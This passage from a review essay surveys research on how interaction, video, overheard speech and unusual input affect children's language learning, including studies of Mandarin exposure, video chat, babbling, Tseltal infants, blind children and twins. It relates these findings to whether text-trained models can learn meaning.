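Bender and Koller end their discussion of children by saying that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that we should not expect machines to do so either. The first claim is a finding about one kind of learner, with a human brain and a few years to learn in. It gives a reason to expect that interaction helps, but it cannot show that every other way of learning fails. The claim that interaction reduces the data a learner needs can be tested without agreeing on a definition of meaning. It predicts that a learner will need fewer words to reach the same level when someone responds to what it does than when it receives the same words and sights with no response.

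## Experiments that vary how infants meet language

Psychologists have tested this prediction mostly on children between six months and three years old. They let two groups hear the same words but respond to only one group. The words are usually foreign or invented, because children are unlikely to have heard those at home.

Keeping everything else equal is hard. A person in the room is more interesting than a recording, looks where the child looks and can use the child's name, so a simple comparison of the two cannot show which difference matters. Some experimenters therefore use a yoked control. They pair each child in the control group with a child who gets real responses, and give the control child the same responses at the same moments, regardless of what the control child has just done.

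### Five hours of Mandarin

Young infants can distinguish speech sounds in languages they have never heard. Between 6 and 12 months, this ability declines sharply for sounds that the language around them does not distinguish. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse the decline in American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes.

Thirty-two infants were randomly assigned to sessions in Mandarin or English. Each infant attended twelve 25-minute laboratory sessions over four weeks, sometimes with one or two other infants. They sat on a blanket about three feet from an adult who read from children's books and then played with toys. Four native speakers took turns, made frequent eye contact and used the infants' names. Ten infants in the Mandarin group and eleven in the English group finished the sessions and the test.

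The test used two Mandarin syllables that English speakers find hard to tell apart. They differed only in how quickly the hiss at the start reached full loudness, after about 30 milliseconds in one and 100 in the other. One syllable played repeatedly. If the infant turned its head when the syllable changed to the other, a mechanical toy started up. On about half the trials, the syllable did not change. The score is the average of the percentage of changes on which the infant turned its head and the percentage of unchanged trials on which it did not, so random turning gives 50%.

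Infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and those who had heard English scored 56.7%, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The two groups did equally well on the English sounds *ra* and *la*, so the Mandarin group was not simply better at the task.

Another 32 infants then got the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard only English, and both did worse than the infants who had met the speakers in person. The recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions, about 49,900 syllables against 33,100. Based on the percentages Kuhl and colleagues report, the DVD infants heard the two test syllables about 3,500 times and the live group about 2,150 times.

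So the amount of speech cannot explain the result, but it is less clear that interaction does. Observers rated the infants' attention on a scale from 1 to 5, and it averaged 3.5 for live Mandarin, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. The live speakers could also say each infant's name, which a shared recording could not. And the live and recorded groups took part in separate experiments, so infants were not randomly assigned to live or recorded speech.

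The American infants exposed to Mandarin heard only 33,100 syllables of it. By Frank's estimate of 18,400 words a day, an average child hears that much speech in a day or two. Afterwards, they did about as well on this contrast as infants of a similar age in Taiwan, who had heard Mandarin all their lives. But they had probably been able to hear the difference a few months earlier, and even the infants who heard only English scored above 50%. Five hours with a responsive adult was enough to restore a fading ability, which is a much smaller task than learning Mandarin.

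### Video chat and recorded teachers

Video chat separates a teacher's ability to respond from their physical presence, because the teacher appears on a screen but can still answer the child. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff used it in *Skype Me!* (2014) to test whether the ability to respond is what matters for language learning. The sample was 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months, with twelve each in live teaching, video chat and recorded video, according to *New research highlights importance of live interaction for children* from I-LABS, a University of Washington research institute.

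The review *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the procedure. In the live and video-chat groups, the teacher called the child by name and played for a while, then taught four invented verbs by doing an action and naming it, as in *I'm meeping this toy*. Children in the recorded group watched a video of the teacher chatting with another child. In the test, two film clips ran side by side, one showing the action the verb named, while a voice asked *Where is meeping?* The experimenters measured how much the toddlers looked at the right clip.

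*Blicking through video chats* (Roseberry, 2011), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, reports that toddlers learned the verbs as well by video chat as in person, and far better than from the recording. In the two responsive conditions, how toddlers looked at the teacher's eyes predicted how much they learned. Hirsh-Pasek concluded in a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (2013) that young children learn language poorly when "merely parked in front of screen media".

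That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The recorded teacher was greeting and answering a child the viewer could not see, which is odd even for television. In programmes made for toddlers, presenters look at the viewer and pause at sensible places. Infants may have learned poorly from the recording partly because it was confusing.

*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem and used a much larger sample of 176 toddlers, aged 24 and 30 months. The researchers taught a new name for a toy in four conditions. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or just looked ahead and smiled at scripted times. According to a World Economic Forum article (2019), both age groups learned the name from a responsive person in the room, and the older toddlers also learned it from an unresponsive one. Neither group learned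 it from a screen, even when the speaker responded. Troseth's explanation is that toddlers do not treat a flat picture of a person as real, so they do not take what they see as meant for them.

Judged by effect sizes, this result looks more like agreement with the video-chat result than a failure to replicate it. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, collected experiments that compared live teaching with teaching on a screen and converted each result to a standardised difference (the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation). A negative number means that children learned less from the screen. Five of the comparisons set live teaching against two-way video in a language task. These comparisons come from the two studies above, an undergraduate thesis by Koppa (2014), and an experiment by Tsuji, Fievet and Cristia (2019). The intervals in the table are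 based on the standard errors that Strouse and Samson list.

| Study | Age in months | Two-way video compared with live | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuji, Fievet and Cristia | 17 | −0.34 | −0.83 to 0.15 |
| Troseth and colleagues, younger group | 24 | −0.28 | −0.87 to 0.30 |
| Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff | 27 | −0.31 | −1.09 to 0.46 |
| Troseth and colleagues, older group | 30 | −0.36 | −0.94 to 0.23 |
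| Koppa | 33 | 0.18 | −0.46 to 0.82 |

A well-known study concluded that video chat works, and Troseth and colleagues concluded that it does not, but both found the same gap between video chat and live teaching, about a third of a standard deviation. The first study treated the two as equal because, in a small sample, a gap of that size is easily compatible with no difference. Troseth and colleagues instead tested whether each group did better than chance. They concluded that toddlers learned in person but not by video because only the in-person group passed that test, which can happen even when two groups' scores are close. An average of the five available comparisons, with more weight for the more precise ones, puts video chat 0.24 standard deviations below live teaching, with an interval from 0.50 below to 0.03 above. Video chat is probably a little worse than a person in the room, but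 nobody has measured the difference well.

### The video deficit

Young children generally learn less from a screen than from a person, a tendency psychologists call the video deficit. Langcog's *Video deficit* publishes the data from Strouse and Samson's analysis of 122 experiments with 3,004 children up to age six. On average, children who watched a video scored 0.53 standard deviations lower than children who saw the same thing in person. The gap was 0.63 for children under three and 0.25 for older ones.

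For language, the gap was only 0.27, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.41. Tasks in which a child watches someone hide a toy on screen and then has to find it in the real room gave a much larger gap of 1.00, which raises the overall average. The Mandarin experiment has the largest gap of all the language results in the collection, at 1.39, about five times the language average. That result could still be right, because learning a sound contrast from running speech is a different task from learning the name of a toy. But the study was early and very small, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap. Strouse and Samson also warn that the whole literature may overstate the deficit, because of weak studies and because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

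The collection cannot settle whether responsiveness closes the gap. Strouse and Samson found no reliable difference between live and prerecorded video, but most of the "live" video was a one-way feed, with a speaker who could not see the child. Only the language studies used two-way feeds, so comparing one-way with two-way video also means comparing hide-and-find tasks with word learning, and no statistical method can separate the two.

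Children still learn from video despite the deficit. EdCentral, which summarises research on education, reports a separate meta-analysis of screen media and vocabulary, with 266 effect sizes and children averaging just over three years old. It excluded studies in which an adult or another child helped. Experiments found an average vocabulary gain with an effect size of 0.30, and 0.20 for television and video. By preschool age the deficit can disappear, at least for stories. In *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, children learned as much from a recorded reader who acted as if responding to them as from a live one. Something that looks like a reply may be enough for a four-year-old who knows how conversations work.

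### Answering a babble

The experiments described so far measure what children take in, but Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) studied the sounds infants make. Mothers played with their eight-month-olds in 30-minute sessions. The experimenters told some mothers to smile at and touch their babies as soon as they made a sound, while other mothers reacted in the same ways at moments unrelated to the baby's sounds. West says in Scientific American's *Vocal Learning Similar in Humans, Birds* that the mothers "did not change how they talked". Infants who got well-timed reactions began to make more mature, speech-like sounds, and kept doing so after the manipulation ended. Imitation cannot explain the change, because the mothers had given them no new sounds to copy.

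A follow-up by Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), added speech. Mothers gave their nine-and-a-half-month-old infants examples of speech sounds, either timed to the infants' babbling or not. According to the review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers said a clear vowel and others said a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard well-timed vowels made more vowels of that kind, and infants who heard well-timed words made more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. Infants who heard the same sort of speech without that timing did not change their babbling. The infants picked up the pattern rather than the particular sounds, so a baby might alternate consonants and vowels as the mother did but with consonants she never used.

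This is the best evidence that a contingent response can matter by itself. Both groups had an attentive mother in the room, and they differed in the timing of her responses. But the experiment measured babbling, so it doesn't directly show whether timing helps a child learn what a word means.

The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes a 2024 experiment that bears on whether responses to babble have to come from a person. More than 60 babies of seven and eight months spent ten minutes in a playroom with either a stranger or a remote-controlled toy car. When a baby in the responsive groups babbled, the car rolled forward and a speaker on it played a vowel, or the stranger made a similar sound, smiled and touched the baby's shoulder. Babies in the yoked groups got the same responses on a schedule unrelated to their own sounds. When the responses then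 stopped for two minutes, babies in every group became more vocal, and the increase was largest among those who had played with the responsive car.

An even simpler version uses no speech. In *Did I just do that?*, infants of six and a half months saw shapes on a screen whenever they made a sound, while a yoked group saw a display that did not depend on their voices. The experiment, with 30 infants in each group, found that infants can learn within five minutes that their voice controls what they see. Infants also expect their voices to affect people. *Social and endogenous infant vocalizations* cites experiments in which a parent stops interacting and goes still, and infants of five to six months respond with more speech-like sounds, apparently trying to restart the exchange.

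Infants of this age, then, are sensitive to whether anything responds to them, even if it is a machine. They learned from the car and the display that babbling has effects, but they did not learn a language's sound patterns that way. In the 2008 experiment, those patterns came from the mothers' speech.

### Learning with nobody responding

In the other direction stands a large body of work on infants who learn from sound that pays them no attention at all. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, asked how a child could find words in speech that has no gaps between them. Their idea was that syllables inside a word predict each other better than syllables on either side of a word boundary. In *pretty baby*, *pre* often comes before *ty*, but *ty* can come before almost anything. The measure is the transitional probability:

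P(Y | X) = (number of times the pair XY occurs) / (number of times X occurs).

Infants heard two minutes of a monotone synthetic voice that repeated four invented three-syllable words in random order, with no pauses or stress. Each syllable within a word predicted the next with certainty, but the probability fell to one third across a word boundary because any of the other three words could follow. Afterwards the infants listened longer to strings that spanned a boundary than to the words. Infants in such tests usually listen longer to what is new, so they had apparently worked out which strings were words.

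Synthetic speech is easy to segment, and later experiments made the task harder. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes one in which English-learning eight-month-olds heard about two minutes of natural Italian and could then tell words with high transitional probabilities from equally frequent words with low ones. Thiessen and Erickson (2013), in *Discovering Words in Fluent Speech*, found that five-month-olds can use statistics to segment speech into words and then use those words to learn which syllable is usually stressed. In *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, newborns tracked the statistics of syllables while asleep, though they retained only the first syllable of each word.

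Sleeping newborns can learn from recorded sounds in statistical experiments, yet nine-month-olds learned nothing from a DVD. Kuhl and colleagues explain that the statistical experiments repeat a handful of items, while their infants had to pick out two syllables from tens of thousands, spoken naturally by four people. This is reasonable, but it implies that interaction matters only when the input is complicated, which is a weaker claim than that infants cannot learn sounds without it. Screens and speakers do not seem to be the problem in themselves either. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites studies in which infants of eight to ten months regained sensitivity to the faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents did other things.

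Statistics alone can also mislead learners. In *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words*, 17-month-olds linked objects both to the words they had segmented and to frequent strings that straddled two words. A child learning English might make the same mistake with *tyba* from *pretty baby*. Hearing a caregiver use only real words for things would give the child a reason to drop such errors, but so would hearing more speech.

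Evidence that children can learn word meanings without a conversational partner comes from overheard speech. In *Learning Words Through Overhearing*, Nameera Akhtar, Jennifer Jipson and Maureen Callanan (2001) had an adult use a new word either to a two-year-old or to another adult while the child looked on. Toddlers of about two and a half learned the words equally well either way. Overhearing also seems to work on video. Strouse and Samson list an experiment by O'Doherty, Troseth and colleagues (2011) in which toddlers of about 30 months who watched a speaker address someone else did just as well from video as in person, a difference of 0.00.

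Children who overhear in these experiments get no reply, but like a bystander in the *bear gone* example, they can see the objects, see who is talking to whom, and work out what the speakers are trying to do. The experiments separate the effect of shared surroundings and visible purposes from the effect of being answered. For two-and-a-half-year-olds learning a few new words, the surroundings seem to be enough. A text-trained model has neither the surroundings nor the replies, so this result gives little support for substituting text for situated interaction.

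### What a partner adds

The experiments leave several candidates for whatever a live partner provides, and they overlap badly.

Attention is the most ordinary explanation, and it accounts for a good deal of the results. Infants looked most at the live Mandarin speakers and learned most from them. But infants who watched the video attended much more than infants who only listened, and learned no more. This is evidence against a smooth relationship between attention and learning, though it would fit a threshold of attention that infants reach only with a real person. The most direct test would be to show infants a recording so engaging that they watch it as closely as they watch a person, and then measure what they learn.

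If arousal is the explanation, another person's presence makes infants more alert and motivated, whatever that person does. *Two Are Better Than One* (Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl, 2018) came close to isolating this effect. Nine-month-olds touched a screen to start Mandarin videos, either alone or next to another infant. Brain recordings showed a more mature response to the Mandarin sounds in infants who had watched in pairs. The other infant knew no Mandarin, so the benefit cannot have come from better information about the language. It cannot have come from the video responding to touch either, because that happened in both groups. Kuhl and colleagues had already pointed to similar findings in birds. Young zebra finches normally need to interact with a tutor to learn its song, but birds that press a key to play the song to themselves learn it too.

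Learning with others does not help everyone. In *I'm Doing Better on My Own*, adults learned vocabulary better alone than with a partner. For children, the benefit can depend on how their peers behave. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) showed 44 preschoolers animated videos of a classroom in which the other children treated each other well or badly, then taught them new words. As the title indicates, the friendlier group helped. The study took place on a tablet, with no real peers present.

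Yoked controls test the effect of timing, and they do so well in the babbling experiments. In word learning, timing is harder to separate from attention, because a well-timed reply also draws the child's eyes. In *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task*, Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley found that responses that depended on the infant increased attention to the object the speaker was naming. Timing may therefore work mostly by getting the child to look at the right thing at the right moment. If so, a well-timed video could have part of the same effect on a child who happens to be looking.

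Live speakers can help show infants what words refer to. When a speaker looks at a toy while naming it, the infant can follow the gaze and hear the word while looking at the toy. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that this helps infants pick out words in the stream of speech, and that the words then make their sounds stand out. Their DVDs showed the speaker's face and the book or toy to preserve this information, but an infant cannot follow the gaze of someone on a screen to a toy on the floor. Kuhl's *Is speech learning 'gated' by social brain* combines the candidate explanations into one hypothesis, that infants have powerful statistical abilities and social contact controls when they apply them to speech.

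How people speak also affects word learning, and a recording can preserve their way of speaking. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* cites an experiment in which 21-month-olds learned new words only from the high-pitched, drawn-out style typical of child-directed speech. Toddlers with larger vocabularies could also learn from ordinary speech, and so could 27-month-olds. This style cannot explain why infants taught in person did better in the Mandarin study, because the DVD speakers used it too. But the experiment shows that the same words can be quite different input when spoken differently, and that what helps a learner can change within six months.

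To settle this, an experiment would give one group a responsive partner in the room and each other group the same conditions with one feature removed. Troseth and colleagues came closest with a two-by-two design, but about 22 toddlers of each age in each cell is too few to determine how the factors combine.

### Minutes of learning and years of it

Sample size is the main weakness of this literature. An experiment with twelve children in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Detecting the average language deficit of 0.27 with the same reliability would take about 215 children in each group, more than took part in Troseth and colleagues' entire study. The effects that small experiments do find will therefore tend to be large, and a null result from one is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

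The experiments also measure learning over short periods. Kuhl and colleagues tested infants 2 to 12 days after the last session, and infants who waited longer did no worse, but this shows retention for less than two weeks. Word-learning studies usually test within minutes, when a toddler may recognise *meeping* but not go on to use it a month later. A null result from a few hours of video is also weak evidence about the effect of hearing television or overheard talk every day for years, because slow learning looks the same as no learning after five hours.

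Experiments that train parents come closer to real life. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a trial in which researchers taught caregivers of twelve-month-olds to notice what interested the child and talk about it. Among lower-income families, the children of trained parents then gained more vocabulary each month. Such a trial cannot show why, because parents who follow a child's interest probably also talk more, and about more useful things. Studies without random assignment provide even weaker evidence. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* links adults' responses to infants' vocabulary in home recordings, but a child who babbles a lot also gets more responses.

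None of these experiments measures how much data interaction saves. That would require varying the amount of speech in each condition and finding how much each group needs to reach the same score. Kuhl and colleagues tested only one amount per condition, and the infants who heard 50% more speech learned nothing, so their study can't establish a ratio. It might be two to one, or no amount of video might have been enough.

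Finally, the experiments cover only a small part of language. They test a sound contrast, a few nouns and verbs, or the form of babbling. None of the live-against-video studies here tests grammar, the subject of most of the argument about text-trained models. It would also be unethical to raise a child for three years without anyone responding to them.

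## Children who grow up with unusual input

Some children have grown up with almost no conversation, and others have grown up blind, unable to speak, or in villages where adults seldom talk to infants. Each group went for years without something most language learners have, so studying them can show how its absence affects grammar and long-term learning. However, researchers cannot control the children's other circumstances, and whatever made a child's input unusual, such as deafness in the family or life on a subsistence farm, may have affected the child in other ways too.

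### English from the television

*Language learning with restricted input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) describes two hearing brothers with deaf parents. Their mother looked after them almost alone and neither spoke nor signed to them. When the researchers first saw the boys, the older one was three years and nine months old and had heard English on television and, briefly, at a nursery school.

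The boy could talk, so he had learned something from this input. But his speech was behind that of other children his age, and he built sentences in peculiar ways. The peculiar sentences matter more than the delay, because a child who is only delayed sounds like a younger child, and this boy did not. An intervention gave him people to talk with, and five months later the odd patterns had gone. In later years his everyday speech and schoolwork were normal, though he still had some weak areas on language tests.

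His brother, who was 20 months old at the start, did not speak. After the intervention he learned language normally, with the older boy as his model. His early silence is weak evidence, because some children with ordinary input say almost nothing at that age.

The case does not prove that a child cannot learn grammar from television. It involved only one boy, who probably watched programmes made for viewers who already knew English. Some of his improvement may have come from getting older. His mother did not sign to him, so until he was nearly four he had had very little conversation in any language, not just English.

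Another hearing child of Deaf parents helps separate these two explanations. *Incidental Word Learning in a Hearing Child of Deaf Adults* (Brackenbury, Ryan and Messenheimer, 2006) follows a child who was learning American Sign Language and English together. Only 20% of the child's language input was spoken English, yet at 16 and 20 months the child's vocabulary in each language was about as large as that of children learning a single language. A small share of English was enough for a child who had plenty of conversation, most of it in sign. The lack of conversation probably held the two brothers back more than the small amount of English did, although this compares single cases.

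### Conversation without a language the child can perceive

Some deaf children have the opposite problem. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* concerns four deaf children in the United States whose hearing mothers spoke to them and played with them. The children had a hearing loss of 70 to 90 decibels in both ears, and ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels. They went to schools that taught through speech, and nobody signed to them. When they were recorded, between the ages of three years and eight months and four years and eleven months, none of them had learned more than an occasional isolated word of English.

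*The Input Matters* distinguishes exposure from access. These children had years of exposure to child-directed speech from an attentive parent in shared surroundings, but they could perceive too little of it to learn from it. They did have interaction, and they used it to invent gesture systems known as homesign. The title of the homesign study indicates that these gestures even had the beginnings of a sign equivalent of a sound system, without any adult model. Interaction can prompt a child to create something like a language, but a child who never receives any English can't learn it through interaction alone.

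### Infants whom adults seldom address

In some communities between these extremes, children hear a great deal of language but little of it is addressed to them. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, recorded children in the highlands of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, where mothers carry their infants on their backs for much of the day. Each child's recording lasted 9 to 11 hours, and a small camera took a photograph every 30 seconds to help the researchers work out whom each speaker was addressing. Because a minute of sound took about 50 minutes to transcribe, they transcribed one hour for each of ten children, from newborn to three years old.

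In randomly chosen clips, people spoke to a Tseltal child for an average of 3.63 minutes an hour and to somebody else for 21.05 minutes. Over a twelve-hour day, that is about 44 minutes of speech addressed to the child and more than four hours of overheard speech. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* puts the Tseltal rate of addressed speech at around a third of the North American rate. The addressed speech came in bursts, mostly in the mornings, and rose to about 13 minutes an hour in the liveliest exchanges of the day.

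Western children usually begin to babble in clear syllables at about seven months, say their first words at about twelve, and combine words soon after eighteen. The Tseltal children fitted this timetable. They produced clear syllables more often between six and twelve months, and all five children aged fourteen months or older combined words. At around one year old, 58% of the Tseltal children's vocalisations were speech-like, compared with about 60% for American children.

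A sample of ten children, each at a different age, cannot reveal a delay of two or three months. Milestones are also a crude measure, because a child with 50 words and a child with 300 have both passed the first-word mark. Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues (2024) remark in *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* that vocabulary may be more sensitive than milestones to how much people talk to a child. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, Marisa Casillas says the results do not mean that child-directed speech is unimportant, and suggests that timing and context matter too.

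The Tsimane of Bolivia may talk to young children even less. Cristia et al. (2019) observed people's daily activities and found that others present at the same time and place were spoken to about four times as much as children under four. They estimated that the children were spoken to for less than a minute an hour, but estimates from audio recordings range from half a minute to a maximum of 4.8 minutes, so the true figure is uncertain. These studies measured the amount of talk but not when children reached milestones, so they are better evidence of how low input can go than of its effects.

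An infant who hears 44 minutes of addressed speech a day might learn entirely from those minutes. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, set out to find whether overheard speech also contributes. They tested Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months who could not yet walk. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in front of two pictures, such as a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones. The infant's score was the share of time it looked at the baby when its mother named the baby, minus the share of time it looked at the baby when she named the corn. An infant who does not know the words should score about zero, even if it prefers one of the pictures.

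The average score was 0.11 for common nouns, and 17 of the 21 infants scored above zero. The oldest infants, aged 14 to 16 months, averaged 0.25, close to the 0.29 that an earlier study found for American infants of that age. Infants could have learned these nouns from speech addressed to them, so Foushee and Srinivasan also tested four greeting terms that Tseltal adults use only with one another, choosing the term by the other person's age and sex. Infants never receive these greetings and could have learned them only by overhearing. The pictures in this test showed faces, such as those of an old woman and a young man.

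The infants' average score was 0.14, and 11 of 15 scored above zero, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). A second analysis, which compared looking before and after the word, gave a highly significant result, but it counted gaze in 20-millisecond slices. Neighbouring slices of a single look are hardly independent, so this analysis overstates the evidence from 21 infants. The infants had probably learned some greetings by overhearing, but the experiment should be repeated with more infants.

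Research on Yucatec, another Mayan language, suggests that speech addressed to children matters more for their vocabulary than speech they overhear. Toddlers in a Yucatec village heard about 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, compared with 605 in Chicago. The variety of words people said to them at 24 months predicted their vocabulary at 35 months, but the amount of overheard speech did not. Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that no study has found overheard speech at home to predict later vocabulary. They suggest that children may adapt, and that those whom adults rarely address become better at following other people's conversations. If so, American toddlers who ignore adult talk are a poor guide to what Tseltal infants can learn from it.

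As in the laboratory studies of overhearing, the infants could also see what was going on, including who was approaching and who replied.

### Understanding without speaking

Beuls and Van Eecke expect errors to fade as a child tries out words and sees whether they work, but a child who never speaks cannot do this. In 1962 the linguist and psychologist Eric Lenneberg published the case of an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to articulate words but understood English. The boy followed spoken instructions and answered yes-or-no questions by moving his head. Many psychologists at the time thought that children learned language by imitating adults and being rewarded for it. Lenneberg argued that this could not be the whole explanation, since the boy had no utterances to reward.

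Karin Stromswold described a young boy who could not speak but could distinguish active and passive sentences with the same nouns and verb, such as *the dog chased the cat* and *the dog was chased by the cat*. This takes knowledge of grammar, because knowing the words alone is not enough to tell which animal did the chasing.

Bishop, Brown and Robson (1990) compared 24 people with cerebral palsy whose speech was impaired with others with cerebral palsy who spoke normally, matched for age and nonverbal ability. The two groups did equally well on a test of grammatical understanding. Those with impaired speech had smaller vocabularies and were worse at judging whether two invented words were the same, perhaps because saying a new word helps people remember it.

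Practice matters more for speech itself. Locke and Pearson (1990) studied a girl who had a breathing tube in her windpipe and was mostly silent from 5 to 20 months. In the two months after doctors removed the tube, she produced only about a tenth of the normal number of well-formed syllables. This fits the babbling experiments, in which infants changed the sounds they made when someone answered them.

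These children could not speak, but they had responsive partners. Lenneberg's boy could nod, and the people around him could rephrase a question when he looked puzzled. The cases therefore show that a learner can acquire grammar without producing sentences, which gives some support to the idea that models can learn grammar by reading. They provide no evidence about whether a learner can acquire grammar without getting responses.

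### What blind people know about appearance

If the meaning of *red* depends on seeing red things, as Kennington argues, people blind from birth should lack it. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a related question in young blind children in *Language and Experience* (1985). One of the children, Kelli, was using *look* and *see* by about the age of three. For her, looking meant finding out about a thing by the best means she had. A sighted child wearing a blindfold tilts its head back when told to look up, but Kelli raised her hands. When her mother said that she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it lightly. When allowed to look, she explored it with her hands.

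Landau and Gleitman asked how Kelli could have learned what *look* and *see* mean. They checked when her mother used each verb and found that the situations alone could not have distinguished the verbs' meanings. They concluded that sentence patterns must have helped, since *look* and *see* occur in different constructions from verbs like *hold* and *give*. This is distributional learning contributing to meaning, but Kelli could also handle objects and talk with her mother. She later understood that colour words apply to physical things and not to ideas, though she could not perceive colour.

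Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) tested how much blind adults know about what animals look like. Twenty people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

The exception is informative because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words. Sighted people readily say that elephants are grey but have trouble describing their shape. If blind people mainly remembered such descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that they instead infer appearance from what else they know, for example that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that the statistics of word use in text also carry information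 about how animals look, which blind people could pick up. The two explanations are compatible, since the knowledge behind an inference about bats may itself come partly from patterns in language.

A later study by Kim and colleagues in Bedny's laboratory found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to give *yellow* as the colour of a banana, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars. So blind people lack the experience of colour and some facts about it, but they understand how it works. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's view that much of a concept lies in its relations to other concepts. It supports the case for text-trained models less directly, because blind people also touch, hear and move among the things they talk about, and can ask questions.

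### Hearing more and learning faster

Children with ordinary lives also differ in how much speech they hear, and researchers have tested whether those who hear more learn faster. In an influential 1995 study, Betty Hart and Todd Risley followed 42 American families for nearly two and a half years. Differences in the parents' speech accounted for 53% of the variation in the children's vocabulary at age three.

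Later research found a much weaker link between caregivers' speech and children's language than Hart and Risley did. Coffey and Snedeker (2025), in *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?*, combined 323 correlations from 71 studies with 4,760 children. The average correlation was 0.24, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.29, so caregivers' speech accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in children's language. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the children who hear more speech than the median child also have above-median language, compared with 50% if there were no link and about 76% using Hart and Risley's figure.

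The results did not differ reliably by whether researchers measured the number of words, utterances or different words, or the average length of utterances. This is partly because parents who talk more also use more different words, with a median correlation of 0.88 between the two counts. Studies with small samples tended to report larger correlations for word variety, which suggests that some weak results were never published.

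Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald (2013) compared speech addressed to toddlers with speech they overheard, using all-day recordings of 29 toddlers in Spanish-speaking families in the United States, most of them poor. Some toddlers heard over 12,000 words addressed to them in a day, and one heard only about 670. Toddlers who heard more addressed speech at 19 months had larger vocabularies at 24 months and recognised familiar words faster. The amount of overheard speech was unrelated to vocabulary. According to Bunce and colleagues, Weisleder and Fernald labelled each five-minute block as mainly speech to the child or mainly speech to adults. A block with both got a single label, so the separation is rough. With only 29 children, a modest effect of overhearing could also easily go undetected.

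Rachel Romeo and colleagues (2018) recorded 36 children aged four to six at home and later scanned their brains while the children listened to stories. Children who had taken part in more conversational turns did better on language tests and had more activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language. The link with brain activity remained when the researchers controlled for family income and education, the children's IQ and the number of words adults said.

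The number of turns, however, depends partly on the child. The recording software counts a turn when an adult and a child vocalise within five seconds of each other, so a quiet child cannot have many. Coffey and Snedeker report an earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies that used this software. The number of adult words accounted for 4% of the variation in children's language, while the number of turns and the number of the child's own vocalisations each accounted for 9%. Counting turns may therefore predict children's language better than counting adult words mainly because it picks out talkative children, rather than because conversation helps them learn.

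The largest study has the same difficulty. UConn Today's *Talkative Parents a Key Factor in Children's Language Development* (2024) reports on the study, in which Elika Bergelson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of recordings from 1,001 children in 12 countries, aged 2 to 48 months. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech themselves, while gender and socioeconomic status made no detectable difference. The study measured how much the children vocalised, not how many words or what grammar they knew, and adult talk included speech to anyone nearby. Software did the counting, and Peurey and colleagues report that the most common system's counts correlate with human counts at a median of 0.77, ranging from 0.51 to 0.89 across sets of recordings. The sample is broad, but the headline about talkative parents assumes that the influence runs from parent to child.

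### Shared genes and children who prompt more talk

Such a correlation could arise in at least two other ways. Parents may pass on genes that help their children with language, and the same genes may make the parents talk more. Children who talk early may also prompt their parents to talk to them more.

Dale, Tosto and colleagues (2015), in *Why does parental language input style predict child language development?*, looked for both in 8,395 pairs of British twins. Parents answered questions about each twin, such as whether they talked to the child while doing chores. Their answers correlated with the children's language at 0.22 to 0.27, close to Coffey and Snedeker's average.

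Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. At age three, the correlation between twins' reported input was 0.85 for identical pairs and 0.70 for fraternal pairs. Both kinds of twins live with the same parents, so Dale and colleagues attribute the greater similarity in identical twins' input to the children's genes. Doubling the gap between the correlations gives a rough estimate that genes account for 30% of the differences in how parents talk to their children. The researchers then used the same method to compare one twin's input with the other twin's language. Genes accounted for a median of 40% of the link between input and language, with estimates from 20% to 73%.

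Removing 40% of a correlation of 0.25 leaves 0.15, which would account for only about 2% of the variation in children's language. This remainder includes the effects of both talk and anything else that family members share, such as money and books.

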